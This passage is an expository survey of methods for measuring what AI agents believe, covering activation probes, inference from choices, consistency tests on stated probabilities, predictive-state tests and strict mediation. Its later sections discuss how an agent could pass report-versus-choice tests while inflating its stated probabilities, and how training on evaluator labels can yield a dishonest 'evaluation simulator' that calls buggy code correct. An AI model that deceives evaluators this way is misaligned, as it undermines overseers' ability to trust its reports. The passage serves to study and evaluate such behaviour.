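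Reading what the agent writes unprompted avoids having to question it, but an agent can hold a belief that it doesn't mention. A model in STOCKTAKE that left the port out of its weekly reasons might still have believed the port was congested. There is some evidence, at least for decisions, that a model's text lags behind. In the grid study, researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move at once. In 753 decisions, the model's written reasoning announced the move it went on to make. In 99.87% of these, the forced choice had settled on a move before the announcement, with a median lead of 523 tokens (pieces of words).

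### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small separate model that an evaluator trains to predict something from the activations, such as where the tiger is, without changing the language model. A linear probe multiplies the activations h by a table of weights W, adds constants c, and converts the result Wh + c into probabilities. The evaluator trains it on examples for which the true answer is known and tests it on others. If the probe predicts well on the test examples, the information is decodable from the activations.

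A probe's output may not be the model's belief. Evaluators usually train probes with the log loss, a proper scoring rule, so a probe does best by giving the probability of each state *given the activations*. Suppose an agent's activations keep a count of "left" reports minus "right" reports, but the agent never uses the count and acts as if the tiger had a 0.5 probability of being behind each door. The correct log odds for "left" are 1.73 times the count. A linear probe trained on the tiger's true location can learn that factor and convert the count into a probability, which the agent never does. After two "left" reports, the probe will output 0.97. Yamin and colleagues raise the general concern that training a probe on labels brings in outside information, which makes the probe's output harder to interpret as the model's belief.

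In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared probes with stated beliefs in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated games with two actions, a larger version of Kuhn poker with three players and 20 cards, and The Chameleon, a party game in which every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements for four of five hidden facts, including an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a different kind of probe.

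Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models have more accurate beliefs than they express. But the comparison favors the probes, which in poker were trained on the true cards in 1,300 recorded hands, while the models had no training on the question. From those hands, a probe can learn how these particular players bet with high and low cards, which a model asked to state its belief can only guess. Comparison with a baseline that always gives the most common answer shows that the probes learned more than how often each answer occurs. It doesn't show whether the additional information came from the model or from the probe's training.

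The researchers call the difference between a hidden fact and the agent's belief about it the observation-belief gap. They measure it against the true value of the hidden variable, not against a posterior, so even a perfect reasoner can have a gap. In one test, an opponent chose its first action with a fixed probability, drawn at random from all values between 0 and 1, and the model had seen up to 30 rounds of play. An ideal reasoner's estimate of that probability has a root-mean-square error of 0.29 before any rounds, 0.12 after ten and 0.07 after thirty. This part of the gap is due to missing evidence. In another test, the model had to find the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs it could see. The payoffs determined the answer, so no evidence was missing and the whole gap was belief error.

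The same ambiguity affects the finding that beliefs get worse as inference requires more steps. When the model had to decide which of two known strategies an opponent was using, the larger models' probes were right more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type of opponent had separate strategies for "red" and "blue" rounds. It fell further or leveled off when the model had to work out each type's strategy from its payoffs. The models may have trouble combining steps, as the researchers argue, but the types may also have been harder to tell apart from the same number of rounds. Measuring how much this contributed would require a reference posterior for each setting.

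In another test, Sobotka and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compute how much the log odds between two possibilities should change after each new observation, then correlate this with the change in the model's decoded or stated belief. For decoded beliefs, the correlation started higher than for stated ones but fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action games, and by the third turn in the other two. An agent that always updated by half the correct amount would still show a perfect correlation, so the researchers also report the slope, which in the two-action games was close to 1 early on and fell below 1 later. This suggests that the models underreact more as the game goes on, although a probe that becomes less precise in longer games could produce a similar decline.

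### Decodable information that the model may not use

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes. Sobotka and colleagues pushed activations in the direction their probes associated with a particular belief, such as that an opponent has a high card. They checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it makes when that belief is true. This happened in about 70% of trials in the two-action games, and in about 50%, which is chance, for gpt-oss in poker. They use the term "belief-action gap" for the model's failure to reliably turn beliefs into choices.

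A weak effect could also mean that the probe found a direction that predicts the hidden fact but isn't the one the model uses. The grid study had a similar problem. Activations late in the model's reasoning predicted how decided it was about its next move. But when the researchers pushed those activations toward a particular move, the model made that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random push. They conclude only that their interventions didn't control the action, not that the model ignores the information.

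*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, because it measures decoded beliefs against a Bayesian posterior. In its task, a model recommends one of three flights to a user with hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. Before each recommendation, the model sees which flights the user preferred in earlier rounds. The paper studies two versions of Gemma 2 9B from earlier research, one trained to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other to predict the user's true choices.

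After four rounds, the beliefs decoded from the version trained on the assistant diverged from the correct posterior by 0.25, compared with 0.40 for the other version. The same method found no such beliefs in the model before either kind of training. This control suggests that the probes were not computing the posterior themselves from a record of the user's choices.

The researchers then replaced part of each model's activations with an average taken from cases in which the user clearly liked or disliked some feature. They checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief called for it and stayed the same otherwise. With the two kinds of cases weighted equally, the recommendation was correct 77% of the time for the version trained on the assistant and 52%, close to chance, for the other version. The belief could still be decoded from the first version's upper layers, but changing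 it there no longer had this effect. Changing a single layer at a single token had no effect anywhere, so an evaluator who tried only that would wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the belief.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave the decoded beliefs to a program that calculates which flight has the highest expected utility. For the version trained on the assistant, the program's choice matched the ideal recommendation 86% of the time, hardly more than the model's own 84%. For the version trained on true choices, the program's choice matched 78% of the time and the model's only 69%. That model's activations therefore contained information about the user that the model didn't fully use in its recommendations.

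### Working backwards from choices

Choices show what the agent was prepared to act on, but they also reflect things other than beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues found that models often assigned a probability above 0.9 to the best response to their decoded belief when the prompt listed that action first. The probability was lower and varied widely when the prompt listed it second. An evaluator who saw only the moves might mistake this effect of listing order for a belief about the opponent.

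Even if an agent has no such habits, we may be unable to determine what it believes. Suppose an agent can open the right-hand door or leave it closed, and it assigns a value of 0 to leaving the door closed. The table describes three agents.

| Belief that the tiger is on the left | Utility of opening if it is on the left | Utility of opening if it is on the right | Expected utility of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
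| 0.8 | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 16 | −12 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 40 | −7.5 | 2 |

All three open the door. Giving them more evidence doesn't help tell them apart either. If they listen and hear the tiger on the right, their beliefs fall to 0.41, 0.15 and 0.04, and all three leave the door closed.

This works because expected utility depends on each state's probability only through its product with the utility, b(s) · u(a, s). Take any other belief b′ that gives every state some probability, and replace the utility with

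u′(a, s) = u(a, s) · b(s) / b′(s)

Every action then has the same expected utility as before. Economists have known about this problem for decades. As *Identification of misreported beliefs* explains, even someone who knew all of an agent's preferences between possible bets could explain them with any belief, given a suitable utility function that depends on the state. Economists usually solve this by assuming that the value of a payoff doesn't depend on the state.

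If the evaluator knows the agent's utilities, the agent's choices show which beliefs it could hold, and varying the stakes narrows the range. Suppose an agent that maximizes reward has one action left in the tiger problem, and the penalty for finding the tiger is L instead of 100. It prefers opening the right-hand door to listening if the probability it assigns to the tiger being on the left is above (L − 1) / (L + 10). If it opens the door when L is 50 but listens when L is 100, that probability is between 0.82 and 0.90.

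The assumption about payoffs can easily fail. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes a surgeon whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. The surgeon thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. A prize of x is worth x to him if she lives and √x if she dies, because her death would make him more cautious. He would rather bet on her survival when the prize is 100, since 100 is more than √100 = 10, but on her death when the prize is 0.25, since √0.25 = 0.5 is more than 0.25. His bets suggest that he thinks survival is more likely than death in the first case and less likely in the second, although his belief is the same in both. In another of Baccelli's examples, a political expert believes that a certain candidate will win, but considers this such a disaster that no prize would matter to her if it happened. Anyone who used her bets to predict the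 election would be misled. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs information about preferences that goes beyond choices.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, uses the ultimatum game to show that proposers with different preferences and beliefs can make the same offer. Proposers often offer half the money, which experimenters have interpreted as a preference for fairness. Manski combines two utility functions with three sets of beliefs about which offers responders will accept, and four of the six resulting types of proposer offer exactly half. One of them cares only about its own money but expects responders to accept an offer with a probability equal to the share they get. Its expected share from offering a share c is c(1 − c), which is largest when c is one half. Another wants a fair division and believes that responders accept even the smallest offers half the time.

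Watching an agent make a long series of choices isn't enough to determine its beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review methods for inferring an agent's rewards and beliefs from such data. In the models they discuss, the belief is about how actions change the state, and the agent's choices can at best reveal the probability of each action in each state. With two states and three actions, these probabilities amount to four independent numbers. Rawat and Rust count 17 in the rewards, beliefs and discount factor that could explain them.

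Researchers usually add assumptions to fill the gap. The most common is rational expectations, the assumption that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. This helps an economist who wants to learn about preferences, but an evaluator who wants to measure whether an agent's beliefs are correct can't start by assuming that they are. Manski doubts the assumption for people too, because someone forming an expectation has the same trouble learning from limited data as the economist. The other option is to treat the reward as known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants only to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could then infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. For a language model, the evaluator writes the scoring rules, but the model may not try to maximize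 the score.

Manski recommends asking people for probabilities and combining the answers with their choices, as survey researchers had increasingly done since the early 1990s. He mostly assumes that the answers faithfully describe what people think, which an evaluator of language models can't take for granted.

### Testing reports against choices

Yamin and colleagues developed a way to test this without knowing the agent's utilities. They gave models information about a patient and asked for the probability of a medical condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then tested whether a near-rational agent that believed the stated probability could make those choices. Such an agent may choose somewhat randomly, but the evidence can affect its choices only through its belief, and its utility depends only on the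 action and the patient's true condition. Without the restriction on utility, any behavior would pass, because we could always say that the agent likes to take that action after seeing that evidence.

One way to test whether a stated probability is the agent's full belief is to check whether its action gives any further information about the true state. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem always says 50%, but opens the right-hand door more often when the tiger is on the left. It must have used evidence that is missing from its report. If the report were its full belief, the action and the true state would be independent among cases with the same report.

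The other test is whether choices move in a consistent direction. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift toward actions that are relatively better for ill patients. The evaluator doesn't know how much better each action is, so the test looks for any numbers d that would make sense of the choices. If q(a | p) is the share of cases with stated probability p in which the model takes action a, then

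Σₐ q(a | p) · d(a)

must rise whenever p rises and the choices change. If no numbers achieve this, no utility function can reconcile the choices with the reports.

The researchers applied both tests to GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four diagnostic tasks. In all 16 model-task combinations, the action contained information about the patient missing from the stated probability. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others, though the average reductions for DeepSeek and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning could be due to chance. Some of the missing information may be harmless. If a model believes 93% and rounds it to 90%, its action can reveal part of what the rounding removed. Choices moved clearly in a consistent direction in 9 of the 16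 combinations, and clearly violated the condition in one, Llama's diagnoses of children with fever.

An agent that passes both tests behaves as if its reports were its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove it holds those beliefs, and that a sophisticated agent could pass the tests deceptively. When there are two states, the tests depend only on which cases have the same stated probability and how the probabilities are ordered. An agent that believes 60%, 85% and 95% but says 70%, 95% and 99% can therefore pass as easily as an honest one. Its choices fit the inflated numbers with a different utility function, just as the same choices fit all three beliefs in the table of agents at the door. The tests can detect a report that leaves out information the agent acts on, but they can't confirm the exact probability that an evaluator would compare with the reference posterior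 to measure belief error.

### Measuring the gap between belief and action

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* combines activations with choices to estimate how much an agent loses by not following its own belief. If E is the average over the agent's estimated belief and u(a, s) is the value of action a in state s, the expected regret of the chosen action a* is

E[maxₐ u(a, s)] − E[u(a*, s)] = (maxₐ E[u(a, s)] − E[u(a*, s)]) + (E[maxₐ u(a, s)] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)])

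The first bracket on the right is this loss, the belief-action gap, and the second is the expected value of perfect state information.

The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in a grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate its beliefs about its position, the key and the door. To estimate its values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding values that would make the observed actions likely. They did all this twice, once for actions the model chose immediately and once for actions it chose after reasoning. The table gives the averages for the 762 decisions in states that the probes were not trained on.

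| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 2.79 | 3.02 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs, even though the decoded beliefs became less certain. But the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the model had the key, so the decoded uncertainty can't come from limits on what the model could observe. Either the model was unsure about something it could see, or the probe failed to decode what the model had represented.

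Much of the measured uncertainty must come from the probe. The overall averages imply that, before reasoning, the entropy was about 1.09 in the states used to train the probes and 2.79 in the others. The researchers chose which states to leave out of the training, and the model had no reason to be less sure of its position in those. Even the lower figure isn't necessarily the model's own uncertainty, because a probe can be overconfident about its training examples. In a separate comparison on 15 positions, the model's answers about which neighboring cells were blocked were all correct, while the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction.

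The rise in uncertainty after reasoning is harder to interpret. In states the probes weren't trained on, they identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The model may have lost track of its position during a long chain of reasoning. But the later probes read only the last three tokens before the move. By then, the activations may mostly represent the move, and the model can still get its position from the grid.

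A probe that blurs the agent's belief also makes the measured belief-action gap smaller. Suppose an agent with one action left in the tiger problem believes with probability 0.95 that the tiger is behind the left door, but opens that door. Its belief-action gap is 99, and the value of perfect information is 5.5. If a poor probe reads the belief as 0.5, the measured gap falls to 44 and the value of perfect information rises to 11, although neither the agent's belief nor its action has changed. The grid results also show a smaller gap and a larger value of information, so some of the apparent improvement may come from less precise probes.

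The estimated values are another source of doubt. They predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. If the estimated values describe the model's preferences badly, a move that fits its actual preferences and belief can look inconsistent with that belief. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the gap could have shrunk because the later values fit better.

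Hiding part of the grid would help separate the model's uncertainty from the probe's. The evaluator could then calculate the reference posterior and see whether the decoded uncertainty rises when the model has less information. The fully visible grid already provides the baseline.

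## Testing a belief when the hidden state is not available

In most experiments so far, a simulator or game stored the hidden state. A doctor who tests a diagnostic program on real patients may have no such record, but can still check what the program's belief implies about observable outcomes. If the program is 90% sure that a patient's infection is bacterial, it should predict that an antibiotic will bring down the fever in most similar patients, and the doctor can count how often that happens.

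A belief b, together with a model of the world, gives every possible next observation a probability under each action:

P_b(o | a) = Σₛ b(s) · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · O(o | s′, a)

In the tiger problem, an agent that believes the tiger is behind the left door with probability b should expect its next listen to produce "left" with probability 0.15 + 0.7b. After two reports of "left", the correct belief is 0.97, and the predicted probability is 0.83. An evaluator can check this prediction without looking behind a door by collecting the episodes that began with two "left" reports and counting how often the third was also "left". The share should be close to 83%, so an agent that still predicts 50% has underestimated it.

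Noise in the observation channel hides part of the error. The table compares the errors of three agents from earlier examples. Each error is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the correct distribution.

| Agent | Belief error | Error in predicting the next report |
|---|---|---|
| Listens once, still says 50% | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Listens once, says 99% | 0.277 | 0.032 |
| Listens twice, uses only the last report | 0.145 | 0.050 |

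The agents that assign 50% and 99% have almost the same belief error, but the 50% agent's prediction error is about four times as large. The 99% agent expects the next report to agree with the last one 84% of the time, while the true figure is 74.5%. This difference reaches twice its standard error after about 80 episodes. An evaluator who could look behind the door would need about 26 episodes.

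The test also depends on the action, and opening a door does not test the belief. The predictions come from both a belief and a model, so a mistake in one can cancel a mistake in the other. For example, an agent that is wrong about which door it is and also thinks its hearing is reversed can still correctly predict what it will hear.

### Selecting a belief by states or by observations

*Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (Jiang, 2025) compares testing by states with testing by observations. To restart a simulator from a given history, a program has to draw a hidden state from the posterior. Doing this exactly is often infeasible, so an engineer may need to choose among several approximate programs. Jiang assumes that one of the candidates is correct.

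The engineer runs the simulator under a fixed policy and records what happens. Latent state-based selection compares the true state at the end of each history with states sampled from each candidate for the same history. Observation-based selection samples a state from each candidate, runs the simulator one step from that state with the recorded action, and compares the resulting observation with the one that actually followed.

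A long history may occur only once, which leaves a single true sample to compare with. Jiang therefore takes two candidates at a time, draws many samples from both for each history, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier then labels the true sample and a fresh sample from each candidate. One label is weak evidence, but over many histories the correct candidate's samples should get the same labels, on average, as the true samples.

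Suppose that after two "left" reports, the first candidate gives a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is behind the left door, and the second gives 0.5. The best classifier attributes every "tiger on the left" to the first candidate. That covers 97% of the true states, 97% of the first candidate's samples and 50% of the second's, so the first candidate wins because its percentage matches that of the true states. When the engineer compares third reports instead of states, the figures are 83%, 83% and 50%.

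The gap is smaller for observations, and Jiang proves that it can never be larger than the gap for states:

TV(P_b(· | a), P_b*(· | a)) ≤ TV(b, b*)

The same process turns a hidden state into an observation, whichever candidate belief the state was drawn from. If two beliefs share 90% of their probability, their predictions therefore share at least 90% too. So if the model is right, a prediction error of 0.33 means the belief error is at least 0.33.

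The belief error can be large even when the prediction error is small, because different states can produce the same observations. If the channel is γ-observable and the state doesn't change before the observation, the belief error is at most the prediction error divided by γ. In the four rooms with the row-or-column sensor, where γ is 0, an agent can be certain that it is on the wrong diagonal and still predict the next report perfectly.

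This tolerance can be useful when a simulator's state includes a variable that never affects anything visible. Observation-based selection does not penalize mistakes about that variable, while latent state-based selection rejects a candidate that makes them.

### A wrong belief that passes the test

In Jiang's main example, the observation at one step carries no information about the state. In the tiger problem, suppose loud music drowns out the third listen, so the agent hears "left" or "right" with equal probability wherever the tiger is. One candidate belief is correct after every history except those with exactly two reports, when it swaps the probabilities of the two doors. After "left, left", it gives a probability of 0.03 that the tiger is behind the left door.

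This candidate predicts the third report correctly, because any belief would, and it is correct at every other step, so it passes observation-based selection. But an engineer who uses it to simulate the fourth listen, after the music has stopped, can get the wrong answer.

The obvious way to simulate is what Jiang calls single-reset. The simulator draws the tiger's position from the candidate once, after the two real reports, and continues from there. The tiger is then on the right in 97% of runs, so the fourth report is "left" with probability 0.17 instead of 0.83.

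In a repeated-reset simulation, the engineer discards the hidden state after every simulated observation, and the candidate draws a new one using the longer history. After the third report, the candidate's belief is correct again despite the bad draw, and the fourth report is "left" with probability 0.83.

Engineers often run such simulations to estimate how much reward a policy will earn from a given history. In the table, ε is the average state or observation error that remains after selection, n is the number of steps left, and V is the largest possible total reward.

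| Selection by | Simulation | Average error in the estimated reward is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Single-reset | ε · V |
| Hidden states | Repeated-reset | ε · n · V |
| Observations | Single-reset | No guarantee |
| Observations | Repeated-reset | ε · n · V |

With ε = 0.01 and 20 steps left, the bound is 1% of V for single-reset and 20% of V for repeated-reset. The repeated-reset bound is weaker because repeated-reset reintroduces the candidate's errors at every step. Jiang illustrates this with an event that recurs at random intervals and a candidate that always believes the next one is due immediately. A single-reset simulation gets the time of the first event wrong and then draws the later intervals correctly. A repeated-reset simulation produces an event at every step.

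The guarantees also depend on which actions the tests covered. The repeated-reset bounds hold when the simulated policy is the one that generated the test data. For a different policy, the error can grow by a factor as large as the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same history. If the test data came from choosing between two actions by coin toss, the ratio for a policy that always takes one of them is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 after ten steps. (Single-reset needs this correction only if the histories come from a different policy.) If the tested agent never took some action, there is no bound for policies that do. For example, an agent that has stopped taking the risky option predicts the safe option's payoff perfectly whatever it believes about the world.

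When only observations of the real system are available, Jiang combines the two kinds of selection. An engineer with several candidate simulators can read the hidden states in each one and use them to select its belief program, then choose the simulator whose predictions best match observations from the real system. If the errors in these two stages are ε₁ and ε₀ respectively, single-reset estimates are wrong by at most (2ε₀ + 3ε₁) · H · V on average over an episode of H steps, provided the simulated policy is the one that generated the data. The method assumes that one of the simulators matches the real system. Even then, two simulators with different hidden states but the same observations would match the data equally well.

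### Whether a state is more than its predictions

Some researchers think this last ambiguity is harmless, because a hidden state is only a convenient way to describe what an agent will observe. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) formalized this view in *Predictive Representations of State*. They define a test as a sequence of actions and the observations that follow them, such as "listen and hear left, then listen and hear left again". The prediction for a test is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation replaces the belief with the predictions for a few chosen tests, from which one can calculate the predictions for all others.

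In their example, a system has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one position left or right at random, except that it stays put if it would go past an end. The action "reset" moves it to the right-hand end. The observation is 1 if the agent resets when the system is already at that end, and 0 otherwise. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to give 1. The probability that a reset gives 1 falls to 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and approaches 0.2 with more floats.

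A belief about this system consists of five probabilities, but two predictions are enough: the probability that a reset now gives 1, and the probability that a float followed by a reset gives 1. Their values are (1, 0.5) after a reset, (0.5, 0.5) after one float, (0.5, 0.375) after two, and so on. No pair occurs twice, so you can tell from the pair how many floats there have been since the last reset.

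Updating just two predictions requires a non-linear rule. Littman and colleagues mostly study a linear version, in which every other prediction is a fixed weighted sum of the chosen ones, and their algorithm finds five tests for this system. They prove that the linear version never needs more tests than the smallest equivalent POMDP has states. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, show that these models are also more general than POMDPs, and Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon (2009), in *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations*, note that some systems with finitely many core tests cannot be modeled by any POMDP with finitely many states.

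Longer tests detect errors that tests of the next observation miss. In the four rooms, an agent that stays put gets the reports "row 1" and then "column 1" with probability 1/8 if it is equally likely to be in either room on one diagonal, and with probability 0 if it is equally likely to be in either room on the other diagonal. In the tiger problem with music, a test that continues to the fourth listen without resetting detects the swapped doors. As future work, Jiang suggests using the disagreement between single-reset and repeated-reset simulations to select beliefs.

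Still, a patient's disease seems to be more than a set of predictions. Supporters of the predictive view can answer that if two diseases respond differently to a treatment, or cause different symptoms ten years later, some test separates them. But a doctor may be unable or unwilling to run that test. The patient also has a reason to care which disease they have before any test has shown it.

The objection is stronger if the difference matters but never shows up in the observations. Two conditions might look the same in a patient under every treatment, although only one can pass to the patient's children. A model whose observations cover only the patient would treat the two conditions as the same state. The spam filter that never asks the user has a similar problem.

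Whether predictions are enough to test a belief depends on what the observations include. Jiang assumes that each observation reveals the reward, so two beliefs that agree on all tests also agree on the value of every policy. Littman and colleagues consider only prediction, not rewards. If the reward depends on something the agent never observes, two beliefs can make identical predictions and still differ in which action is best.

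### What good predictions require of an agent's memory

An evaluator can also learn something about an agent's memory from how well it predicts. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) studies agents that bet on tests. The agent has some history and bets on whether a particular test will succeed, then the environment carries out the test's actions. Suppose the better bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent makes the other bet with probability w. Its regret, as a share of the best possible chance of winning, is

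w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose an agent has heard either "left, left" or "right, right, right, left". Both histories end in "left", but the correct belief for the left door is 0.97 after the first and 0.03 after the second, and the next report will be "left" with probability 0.83 after the first and 0.17 after the second. An agent that remembers only the last report has to bet the same way in both cases. If it always bets on "left", its regret is 0 in the first case and 1 − 0.17/0.83 ≈ 0.79 in the second, an average of 0.40. Randomizing its bets raises regret in the first case as much as it lowers regret in the second, so the average stays the same. An agent with a lower average regret on these two histories must therefore remember something that distinguishes them.

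Nayebi proves this in general. Suppose an agent's memory merges two histories, and a test succeeds with probability at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other. If such cases make up a share q of the evaluation, the average regret is at least q · 2γ / (1 + 2γ). This bound holds even if the agent is suboptimal or stochastic.

An even-odds bet, like a choice between two doors, reveals little about how likely the agent thinks an outcome is. Nayebi shows that even perfect performance on such bets may not determine the agent's predictive state. To recover that state, the evaluator can let the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that wants to win should choose the test only if it thinks the test is more likely to succeed than the lottery.

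With K lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced, the share of choices in which the agent prefers the test estimates the test's true probability. The mean squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is the agent's average regret. With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05 if the agent has no regret and at most 0.15 if its average regret is 1%. In the tiger example, an error of 0.05 in the probability of the next report corresponds to an error of about 0.07 in the belief about the door.

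The theorem implies only that the agent's memory must distinguish certain histories. It doesn't show that the agent stores a probability distribution or would report one if asked. Nayebi also stresses that no such result can prove that an agent must make distinctions the tasks never test.

### Making predictions depend on the stated belief

A language model can state a belief and then ignore it when making predictions. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls a model leaky if it can still read the history after writing its belief. Such a model could write the same meaningless sentence every time and still predict perfectly from the history, so its accuracy would not be evidence that the stated belief is good.

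The proposed remedy is strict mediation, in which the model reads the history and writes a description of the current state. It then writes a description of the next state using only this description and the action, and predicts the next observation from the next-state description and the action. If two histories lead to the same description but require different predictions, the model must get at least one prediction wrong.

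Gao and colleagues prove that, under strict mediation, if the model's predictions are perfect, the description retains everything in the history that helps predict the next observation. If the predictions are imperfect, the description has lost at most ε of this information, where ε is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's predictions from the correct ones. Suppose an agent has heard two reports about the tiger but writes down only the last one. For its best possible predictions of the third report, ε is 0.050 nats, as in the table above, which is exactly how much predictive information its description has lost.

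The researchers tested the method with language models of up to 32 billion parameters on two text games, TextWorld and ScienceWorld, in which the model sees only part of the simulated world. The training rewards did not use the hidden states. The researchers later compared the descriptions with the facts needed to produce the next observation, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missing and unnecessary facts and has a maximum of 1. The table shows the largest model's results on TextWorld observations that depended on at least four facts.

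| Model | F1 of predicted observation | F1 of stated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 0.693 | 0.425 |
| Strict | 0.706 | 0.531 |

The strict and leaky models predict almost equally well, but the strict model's descriptions are better. This fits the theory that a leaky model can predict well without an informative description. When a smaller model had to predict nine steps ahead, the F1 scores for its descriptions were 0.210 with strict mediation and 0.106 without, so even the strict model's descriptions were mostly wrong.

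Strict mediation guarantees only that the *model* can get the information out of its description. A reader might understand the words differently. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by restricting the descriptions to a vocabulary that matches the simulator's. The guarantee also covers only the next observation, so an empty description would pass at the step when music drowns out the tiger. Gao and colleagues evaluated predictions, not decisions, so an agent built this way might still act on something it hadn't written down. An evaluator could prevent that by choosing the agent's actions from the description alone.

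### Feedback and honest answers

The alternative is to train an agent to answer honestly when asked about the hidden state. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study when this can work. They call a variable latent if the developers can't observe it, even if the agent can. The developers can reward answers based only on what they themselves observe.

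Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and truthful if it gives the correct answer. After two reports of "left", an honest agent says that the tiger is on the left and is wrong 3% of the time. They prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for sufficiently capable agents when the observation limit is zero, meaning that the agent's observations settle the question. An evaluator can't recover an agent's belief from an honest answer, because an agent that assigns "left" a probability of 51% gives the same answer as one that assigns it 99%.

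The difficulty comes from questions that the evaluator can't answer correctly. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If the engineer always misses one subtle kind of bug, and the training data include it, the agent gets the most reward by calling the faulty code correct. They prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that maximizes the reward is dishonest. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator, because it gives the answer it expects the evaluator to consider true.

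The impossibility theorem covers the more favorable case, in which every training label is correct. If the training code never contains the subtle bug, an honest agent and an evaluation simulator give the same answers and receive the same rewards. When they later encounter the bug, only the honest agent reports it. A training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may therefore produce either one.

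"May" matters here because the theorem doesn't give a probability. "Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, the method could produce either agent. The abstract rules out certainty for any feedback-based method that depends only on behavior, but the formal theorem also requires the method to be indifferent. A training method might favor one of two agents that behave identically, for instance because a neural network learns one of them more easily. If developers knew that their method favored honesty in this way, the theorem would not apply. The theorem doesn't show that real methods favor honesty, or that developers could know if they did.

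Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so an agent with unfamiliar concepts could be harder to question. Their theorem about learnable mistakes requires that the agent's answers affect only its reward, which excludes agents whose answers change what happens next. They leave feedback based on the agent's internal activity to future work.

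Strict mediation doesn't avoid the problem, because two agents can write the same descriptions throughout training and different ones later. But it lets an evaluator keep testing after training, as long as the disputed fact has visible consequences. If an agent describes faulty code as correct and has to predict from that description what the code will do, its prediction will be wrong when someone runs the code on an input that triggers the bug. If nobody runs such an input, its predictions will be as good as an honest agent's.
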